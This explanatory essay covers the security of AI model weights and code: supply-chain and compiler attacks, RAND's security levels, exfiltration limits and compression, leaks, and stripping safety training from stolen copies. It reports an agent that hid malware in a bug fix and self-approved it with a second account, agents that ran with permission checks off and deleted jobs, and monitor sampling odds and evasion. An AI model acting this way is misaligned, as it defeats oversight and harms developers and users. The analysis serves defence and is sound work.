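- **Reproducible builds.** Several people independently turn the same source code into a program and check that they get identical files. This can expose a tampered build server. It would not have caught the XZ backdoor if everyone had started from the official download, because the malicious files were already in it. One crucial script was missing from the public repository, but downloads often include extra files, so the difference didn't look suspicious.

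Provenance records, which show where software came from, may not reveal tampering. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*, the malware stole temporary login tokens from an automated build service and could reportedly create valid SLSA provenance records. A customer who checked the origin of a malicious package could therefore have been wrongly reassured.

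Security settings protect only the computers that have received them. OpenAI had begun tightening its package settings after an earlier attack on another tool, Axios. But VPN Central's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit* reports that the two infected devices did not yet have the new settings, which would have blocked the malicious package.

### Can clean source code produce a malicious program?

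Even reading the source code of everything they use isn't enough to protect developers from tampering. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described an attack on a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

First, the attacker changes the compiler's source code so that the compiler secretly adds a master password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes into any new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker compiles the altered source code once, then restores the original.

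From then on, the source code of the compiler and the password program no longer contains the tricks, so reading it doesn't reveal them. But the compiler on the computer still contains them and adds them to any new compiler that someone builds with it. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, published it in 2005 and later applied it to GCC, a widely used compiler. To test a suspect compiler, a checker follows three steps:

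1. Use a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect's source code. Call the result X.
2. Use X to compile the same source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

X and the suspect compiler contain different machine code because different compilers built them. But if the suspect contains no hidden code, both follow the same source code, so they should produce identical files when they compile it. If the suspect has been adding hidden code to each new version of itself, it will differ from Y, the file X produces from that source code.

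The test works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden tricks, though it can have other faults. Each compiler must also always produce the same output from the same input, and the computer that compares the files must be trustworthy. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code for backdoors. The method still makes Thompson's attack much harder, because the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that a checker might choose.

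A model that writes training data for its successor plays a similar role to the compiler in Thompson's problem, and Banerjee warns that a poisoned model could pass on its poison this way. Draganov and colleagues' teacher models similarly passed on a preference through text that looked innocent.

Wheeler's test doesn't work on models, because training the same model twice doesn't give identical weights. A developer could train a second model on data from an unrelated teacher and compare how the two behave. But the models would differ in many harmless ways, and the developer would have to work out which difference, if any, was the backdoor.

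## Can the controls keep out determined outsiders?

Planting poisoned text on the web is slow and uncertain, but a skilled attacker with enough money can instead break into the developer's systems and change the code or weights directly. No defence stops every attacker, so the useful measure of a developer's security is the strongest attacker it can resist.

### RAND's scale

The most widely used yardstick comes from the research organisation RAND. To find out how someone might steal a model's weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It kept an attack route on its list if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the route likely to appear, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

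They ended up with 38 routes, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The routes fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing login details
- attacking the access control system itself
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights
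- attacks specific to AI, such as prompting a model to run malicious code
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no internet connection
- gaining physical access to equipment
- tampering with products and services the developer buys
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes and described a security level to match each one. This is a simplified version:

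| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of their operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions such as prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Thorough standard corporate security, with weights kept on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, interfaces that resist copying, defences against insiders |
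| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Stronger isolation and physical security, protection for weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, closely vetted hardware and suppliers |

The levels are approximate. RAND averaged its experts' estimates of what each class of attacker could do, and the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. The five classes are also points on a continuum, so an attacker with $3 million doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

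Team size and budget have become worse measures of what attackers can do since 2024, because AI can now do much of the work. In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026), as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give an intruder its weights, which should be protected by further controls. But the team was much smaller than the ten people SL3 is supposed to withstand. Defenders can use AI too, but a developer that reached SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since probably no longer meets it.

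### Getting past a correct access list

Several of the attack routes RAND describes work even if a developer's access list names exactly the right people and all of them are honest. A computer can check whether someone has the right credentials for an account, but not who is using it.

Stolen credentials are the simplest case. After an engineer logs in, the laptop usually stores a session token so that the engineer doesn't have to log in again for every action. Malicious software on the laptop can use that token even if the engineer logged in with a hardware key. Anthropic makes its most privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen token is useful. Copying weights the size of Kimi K3's in an hour would require a steady 3.5 gigabits per second, which should be noticeable, but a thief would still have plenty of time to change a setting or a line of code.

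Misuse of a stolen account can also look normal. Anthropic has seen attackers take over customers' accounts or access keys and use them against those customers. It caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's latest risk assessment on the security blog ai.rud.is.

The access system can also be faulty. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting human feedback. The flaw gave them a key to models they weren't supposed to use, even though the access list was presumably correct throughout. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access was available for several weeks, and that for about two of them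 it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors could run the model but not edit it, and they never reached the weights.

More capable attackers look for zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. They might use several in a sequence, called a chain, with one getting them onto a laptop, a second giving them an administrator's powers there, and a third getting them onto a server. A developer can't patch an unknown flaw, so it has to make sure that one failure doesn't expose everything, and watch for odd behaviour afterwards.

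The cryptography behind the controls may also be weakening. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. US authorities added that it was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report. Digital signatures often depend on the same mathematics as encryption. If an attacker could calculate a developer's private key from its public key, they could sign a corrupted checkpoint and every server would accept it. Developers can move to newer signature methods, but they would have to replace the old ones everywhere, including in the programs that check signatures.

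Attackers can also get in through a company's offices or suppliers. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Such a device could record discussions of who holds which permissions, which systems are about to change and who is unhappy at work. It couldn't modify a model itself, but that information would help someone plan a break-in or choose an employee to bribe.

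Attacks through software suppliers used to take years, as the XZ Utils backdoor did. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without their normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent hid malware in a genuine bug fix, submitted it to an open-source project, and used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. ai.rud.is notes that the agent had picked the wrong target, and describes the attack only as an attempt.

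That trick defeats two-party approval wherever one attacker can obtain two accounts. Getting two accounts is harder inside a company, because each should belong to an employee. But attackers also apply for jobs, and one who was hired would be on the access list legitimately. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US financial regulators it had been targeted by people "seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue.

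### Does protection against theft also prevent tampering?

RAND designed its scale to cover the theft, copying and imitation of weights. It explicitly leaves out the integrity of weights, the secrecy of source code and the misuse of legitimate access, which RAND considered important but too much for one study. A developer could therefore in principle reach a high level and still have no reliable way to notice that someone had altered its model. Press coverage sometimes gets the scale's scope wrong. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), for example, describes it as also measuring protection against tampering.

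RAND concentrated on weights for practical reasons. Weight files are large, so copying them takes time, and most people who use a model don't need to read the whole file. A model's architecture, the design that specifies how its weights fit together, is tiny by comparison, and RAND pointed out that an engineer could memorize it and leave the building with it.

The size of a model's weights helps protect them against theft, but much less against tampering. Suppose a developer limits outgoing traffic from the systems that store its weights to 10 megabits per second. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would then take two weeks, giving the security team a good chance to notice, though copying 40 megabytes of source code would take only 32 seconds. An attacker changing the weights may need to send very little data. Huynh and Hardouin's moon-landing edit to GPT-J consists of two lists totalling about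 20,000 numbers, or roughly 40 kilobytes, and a limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't affect them because the attacker would be sending them in.

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights. Two of them, the limit on outgoing data and the restriction on where cloud storage can be located, mainly prevent theft. The other eight, such as two-party approval and network segmentation, should also hinder tampering, since a saboteur also has to get in.

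None of the ten verifies that the weights are still the approved ones. Signatures and comparisons with a reference hash do that, and Anthropic describes some work of this kind elsewhere. A developer that wants to detect changes to the weights as well as keep them secret has to include those checks itself, because reaching a higher level on RAND's scale won't necessarily add them.

The goals of preventing theft and preventing tampering differ most for open models. Nobody needs to steal a model they can download for free, but a hospital that runs one still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy. RAND argues that once a developer has published a model, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it," which is right about theft but wrong about tampering.

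### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper based this on two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who has researched security at the two companies and used to work for the National Security Council at the White House, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that stopping a country like China would take much more.

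Anthropic disputed how these reviews had been described, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise rating, since outsiders can't see whether a company's rules work in practice and could rate its security too high or too low. But the precise rating matters less than it seems, because Anthropic itself says it can't reliably stop the best state hackers.

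Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers who use new chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the developer). Anthropic says that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard.

Anthropic also expects keeping attackers out to get harder. Each new data centre gives attackers another target, and some providers' security is less mature than others'. AI models improve attackers' skills faster than defences improve. Anthropic's own safeguards also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because they make it harder to misuse Claude through the normal service or to train a rival model on its answers. A company can easily miss this effect if it judges each safeguard separately.

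The stakes have also risen. The August report revealed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic still protects it only to the standard it adopted in 2025.

Anthropic hasn't published everything an outsider would need to judge the ten controls. The site ai.rud.is found that the company had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Withholding this information is sensible because a public list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it also means readers can't tell whether, say, two-party approval has an exception large enough to defeat it.

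### What went wrong without an attacker

The August report is most useful for its accounts of ordinary mistakes, several of which involve the controls that would have to stop an intruder.

In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee nor these agents, and Anthropic found out only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such clusters.

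An intruder who got into that employee's account could have done the same thing on purpose. They could also have changed a job instead of deleting it, which might not have prompted anyone to investigate.

Where monitoring does exist, it may cover little of the traffic. Anthropic checks 25% of potentially consequential actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of certain other internal traffic in which models use tools. Suppose an intruder hijacked an agent in that second group and made 100 requests. The chance that the monitor would sample at least one is

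1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

With 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one is sampled rises to 86%. At the 25% rate, ten requests give a 94% chance. These figures are upper limits on detection, because the monitor also has to flag a sampled request as suspicious. Anthropic's researchers then review about 50 cases a week by hand.

Anthropic also trained several generations of models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, from an experiment about deceptive behaviour, before anyone noticed. Researchers had marked the original files with canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that mark documents developers should not train on. But people had copied some files to other websites before the researchers added the markers, and Anthropic had set up its own filters wrongly. Nobody had planted the transcripts to do harm. But Anthropic knew what this material looked like and still let it through,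 so it would have been even less likely to filter out material that an attacker was trying to hide.

The longest failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting turned off the biological-weapons filters for contractors giving feedback on Anthropic's models, along with the log of what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic reviewed stored transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Access controls should not let anyone turn off both a safeguard and its log with a single setting.

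None of this shows that Anthropic is worse than its competitors. It has published far more about its failures than they have, and a company that hid the same mistakes would look safer.

### OpenAI and the planted recorder

Former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the planted recorder, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns with top executives and the board even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The staff argued that the controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

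These anonymous recollections mostly concern leaked information, and they don't show that anyone altered a model. But a company that has trouble protecting conversations in its meeting rooms may well have the same trouble with what its staff type.

Reuters also reported, citing two people, that OpenAI had begun to change its approach. Later that month, the company told the Financial Times that it took protecting its technology, data and people "seriously and as a matter of national importance." Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put turnstiles in its offices and enclosed some areas in tents. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has also recruited people from US intelligence, to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building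 that other employees can't enter and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Tents and turnstiles help protect against physical intrusion and spying by visitors, but they do little against zero-days or stolen session tokens, which a foreign government's hackers can use remotely.

### The price of a higher level

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that the companies should isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. Each of these steps slows research.

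Isolation means a researcher can't simply download a new software package, search the web from the machine running an experiment or ask an outside AI service for help. Someone has to check each file before it enters the protected network and the results before they leave. Stricter supply-chain control adds another delay. If fewer people have access, a researcher who wants to test an idea on the newest model may have to ask someone with access to run the test.

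If 500 researchers each lose half an hour a day to approvals and transfers, the company loses 250 working hours a day, equivalent to about 31 full-time researchers, or 6% of the team. The loss could be much larger if people stop trying ideas because getting approval is too much trouble. Delays may hold up AI agents' work more than people's, since agents work faster and could run more experiments in an hour.

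Rosen thinks developers should accept this trade-off, and wants the US government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who was also among the experts RAND thanked in 2024, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to." The main argument for their view is that a company can make up six lost weeks of research but can't recall a stolen model. Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, so its managers will tend to spend too little on preventing theft.

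Few people openly defend weak security. Objections to stronger security appear mostly in the conditions that companies attach to their promises. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach SL4 but won't commit to meeting the policy's industry-wide standards alone. Google DeepMind likewise recommended levels up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research in its 2025 safety framework, but warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. These conditions reflect a worry that a careful developer that slows down will be overtaken by a careless one, whose models will then be both more capable and easier to steal.

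The worry is reasonable, but it is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not pay. It is a good argument for applying the rules to everyone, as Neuberger wants.

Another objection is that secrecy achieves little if similar models are already available. A blogger at ai.rud.is complains that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations while GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, has no such limits. If that comparison is right, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5. But it is one person's opinion and doesn't cover Model 2. The availability of similar models also doesn't weaken the case for protecting integrity, because customers rely on the developer's own copy.

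A developer could put its strongest unreleased model on an isolated network and keep ordinary SL3 protection for the models it sells. RAND acknowledges that isolation is difficult for most models because companies have to keep them online for customers, but an internal model has no outside customers. RAND also suggests that security could vary with the risk each model poses.

RAND's idea of interfaces that resist copying would also reduce the burden on researchers. They could send a model questions, run standard tests and measure its internal activity without being able to open the weights file. To prevent tampering, the same interface could refuse every change except a few approved kinds, such as starting a training job from signed code. Researchers with unusual needs would still have to ask for more access, but most wouldn't notice the difference on a normal day.

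By the time its models can automate research, Anthropic plans to have completed what it calls moonshot projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. thezvi thinks this would be useful but far from sufficient, because better security doesn't address a badly aligned model or a company that abuses its power.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers tampering as well as theft. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties."

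The California law requires developers to have a policy, publish it and follow it. It doesn't set a minimum level such as SL3, so a developer can comply by honestly describing modest protections. The provision covers weights but doesn't mention source code or system prompts. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or modification, counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign agency secretly modified a model to write insecure code, the developer might never have to report it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies this size.

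The EU goes further. The law firm CMS, comparing the two systems in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, rates the EU's measures as the most comprehensive in place. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. CMS has little doubt that Mythos falls within these rules, and Anthropic has signed the code.

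Under the code, a developer must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. State hackers are not part of this minimum, although a developer should add any other attackers it expects. The minimum is closer to RAND's SL3 than to its SL4, so it requires about the same level of security that the leading companies say they already aim for.

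The code mostly describes the danger as unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. Its measures against insiders also cover sabotage and include checking training data for signs of tampering. But the security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. That exemption would make sense if theft were the only danger, because no thief would bother to steal such a model. It is a mistake for tampering, because thousands of businesses might still depend on the model.

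Company frameworks fill some of these gaps, but a company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy "a voluntary framework". Version 3.4 was in force in December 2026, and three revisions had taken effect since late April. Some changes were improvements, but outsiders can't rely much on a rule that the company can change within weeks, unless a law like SB 53 obliges the company to follow whatever it has published.

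### Who checks

Enforcement depends on someone checking whether developers comply. California relies largely on developers' own publications, incident reports and whistleblowers, and doesn't require an independent audit of their security. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It needs skilled staff to do this well, and it competes for them with the companies it supervises.

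Private reviewers can help find weaknesses in a company's controls. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems that employees have, so that they could review its safety, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Earlier that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring of its own models and found several new weaknesses. All were less severe than the ones Anthropic already knew about, so the result offers limited reassurance. By August, Anthropic had fixed some of the new weaknesses.

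Employee-level access is much better than relying on public documents, roughly as RAND did when it reviewed Anthropic. But Anthropic decides whether to grant that access and what the reviewers may publish. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request an outside review of the risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August edition.

Reviewers also tend to examine the risks a company worries about, which for weights usually means theft. A company could test its defenses against tampering directly by hiring a team to replace an approved checkpoint with a slightly altered one, without telling the security staff, and measuring how long the staff take to notice.

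## What happens once a copy is outside?

The controls described so far run on computers that belong to the developer or its partners, so they don't protect a copy on a thief's computer. Whoever holds the copy can edit it freely without affecting the original.

The developer can't get the copy back. A court can punish the person who took the files or order a website to delete them, but every download is another copy to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that once weights are released, the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly", and that safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

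### What has got out so far

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, but about a week after the announcement someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but too many people already had them. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop.

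In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face without the company's permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early customer. The leaker in that case, and apparently in LLaMA's, had received the weights legitimately.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. It mentions leakage as a separate route, which helps explain why it reports no thefts even though these two models leaked. The distinction helps a security team decide what to fix, but it makes no difference to someone who downloads the copy.

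In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, but not any model weights. It had published an update to the tool on npm, a public library of software packages, and included a file that could be used to unscramble the program. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Anthropic blamed the leak on human error and promptly removed the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. Days earlier, Fortune (2026) had revealed that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 other files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

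Anyone with the code could search it for weaknesses, read about dozens of unreleased features, or build a modified Claude Code. A modified copy could give Claude different instructions and tools, but the archive didn't contain Claude's weights, so nobody could use the leak to retrain Claude. The leak also didn't change the version that Anthropic distributes.

Linwei Ding's case involved theft, but again not of weights. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and uploaded them to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. Prosecutors said that Ding pasted material into a notes app on a work laptop and saved it as PDFs, which got past Google's checks. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice said the evidence showed that Ding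 meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, which may deter other engineers but doesn't recover the files.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Fireworks first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). But a month later it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 describes the incomplete models as incomplete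 weights.

None of this shows that the intruders left with a working model. Some of the models on Fireworks' machines were open-weight ones that anybody could download, including those Notion ran inside its own product. The intruders may not have wanted a copy of a model at all. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Some victims have faced bills of $1 million.

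The delay between the two notices is a reason for caution about the official record. A company may need weeks to work out what an intruder accessed, and sometimes it never does. It may also have no duty to tell the public. The lack of a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weight files are so large that limits on outgoing data can make them slow to steal. When Anthropic introduced early limits in 2025, it said it expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into most of the company's other systems would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before being noticed. As a side benefit, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

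Take a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours.

A thief could copy a 1,000-gigabyte file of model weights in less than a day. If the developer limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, copying the file takes 1,000 days, or 500 if the thief first compresses it to half its size. The thief could still copy a 100-megabyte code repository in less than three hours under that limit.

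How much the delay helps depends on how likely the security team is to notice the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the developer has a fixed chance, *p*, of detecting the thief each day. If the copying takes *T* days, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − *p*)ᵀ.

With *p* at an illustrative 1% and a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, the results are:

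| What the thief sends | Size | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 bits each | 1 TB | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| The same, compressed to half | 500 GB | 500 | 0.7% |
| Weights at 1.15 bits each | 144 GB | 144 | 24% |
| Weights at 0.1 bits each | 12.5 GB | 12.5 | 88% |
| Source code | 100 MB | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Compression helps the thief far more than the time saved would suggest. Halving the file makes success about 150 times more likely.

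The rows for 1.15 and 0.1 bits use figures from Brown and colleagues' experiments. A thief can compress a model more than developers already do, because theazcompressed version doesn't have to run quickly. The thief only has to rebuild a working model from it later, and can repair some of the damage with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell by only 1.6%. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

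Compression saves less space when a model's developer already stores it compactly. Kimi K3 uses about 4.5 bits per weight, so at 1.15 bits it would shrink from 1.56 terabytes to about 400 gigabytes, less than a fourfold reduction.

It is also unclear how well the method works on the largest models. When the team compressed a 7-billion-weight model to 1.52 bits and retrained it on only 50 million tokens, it scored 48.5% on the same test. Guessing would score 25%, and the model's makers reported about 70% for the original. The 0.1-bit figure is more speculative. It comes from measuring how closely a 70-billion-weight model's compressed weights matched the real ones, which doesn't show that the rebuilt model would work.

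A cap of 1 gigabyte a day is most practical on machines that only store or train models, because machines that serve customers have to send them answers. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, so the cap would cover about 33,000 users, while a popular chatbot has many millions. The developer can instead set the limit to match the expected traffic and inspect everything that leaves, but a thief who has taken over a server could hide pieces of the weights in answers to accounts the thief controls. Pictures, audio and video can hide much more data than text.

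Network limits also don't stop an employee from leaving with the weights on an external drive, and they don't protect a second copy held by a partner with looser rules.

A cap can be useful even if it only delays the thief. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a thief who needs longer than a year may end up with a model no better than one available for free. To make copying a 1-terabyte file take a year, a developer could allow up to 2.7 gigabytes a day, or about 0.4 gigabytes a day if the thief can compress the weights to 1.15 bits each.

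Brown and colleagues also tested defences that act on the weights themselves, such as making them harder to compress. They favour forensic watermarks, patterns hidden in the weights that let a developer prove where a copy came from. Watermarks are cheap, and Mensch said the leaked Mistral model had one. They can help identify a leaker but don't stop anyone from using the copy. Bengio and colleagues add that making watermarks survive changes to the model is an unsolved problem.

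### What the holder of a copy can change

If a thief takes only the weights, the copy runs without the safeguards in the developer's service, such as filters for requests and answers and staff who ban abusive accounts. The copy keeps whatever the model learned in training, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the holder can remove that tendency with further training.

Researchers have found that removing a model's safety training costs very little once they have its weights. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. A year later, in *Badllama 3*, Volkov did the same to a model with 70 billion weights in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and to the version with 8 billion weights in one minute.

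A model the size of Kimi K3 would cost more to modify, mainly because it needs more hardware. Its weights alone would nearly fill 20 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those at an illustrative $3 an hour each would cost $60 an hour. Training usually takes more memory than running the model, so it would probably need more than 20 processors. The total might be thousands of dollars, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions that leading models cost to develop.

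Someone who holds a copy can add behaviors as well as remove them. Most people who modify open models have ordinary reasons, such as improving a model's use of a minority language or teaching it to draft legal documents. But someone could also give a copy a secret loyalty and pass it on as the original, much as Huynh and Hardouin passed on a model in which they had planted a false fact about the moon landing.

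A copy can also help someone attack the original. A person who tries thousands of jailbreaks on the developer's service risks losing their account, but someone with the weights can try millions in private and then use the successful ones on the live service. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and an exact copy should be even more useful. The attacker couldn't change the developer's weights this way, but could get past the safeguards that depend on them.

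Once the developer learns of such a weakness, it can fix its own service for all its customers, but every copy outside keeps the weakness until its holder chooses to fix it.

### Training models to resist changes

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive even when an attacker has the model's weights. One approach is to train the finished model so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported protections that lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile training. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat both. The defences may fail because the knowledge is still in the weights, so someone can train the model to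 use it again. Shone and Dunlap found that most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data, so the models would not learn the dangerous material in the first place. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data, then attacked them by training them on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted well, outperforming models whose protections were added after training by more than ten times.

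These are the most encouraging results so far, but the models were small and the attacks were limited. A government laboratory could assemble more text and train for longer than these attackers did. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so someone with a copy could connect it to a search tool and recover part of the missing information.

Filtering also works only for knowledge that the developer can identify and is willing to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities, but a model that knows less about dangerous viruses may be less useful to people developing vaccines. Hacking is harder to filter out because much of it relies on ordinary programming skills. Filtering also doesn't make it any harder to edit the model in other ways, such as removing its refusals or giving it new aims.

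Before publishing a model's weights, developers can test how dangerous a modified version would be. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists such tests, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI retrained its open gpt-oss models in this way and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. This result is reassuring about the attacks OpenAI tried, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep them for years and try methods invented after OpenAI's tests.

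### Learning from the model's answers

A rival can also use distillation to imitate a model without getting its weights. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them.

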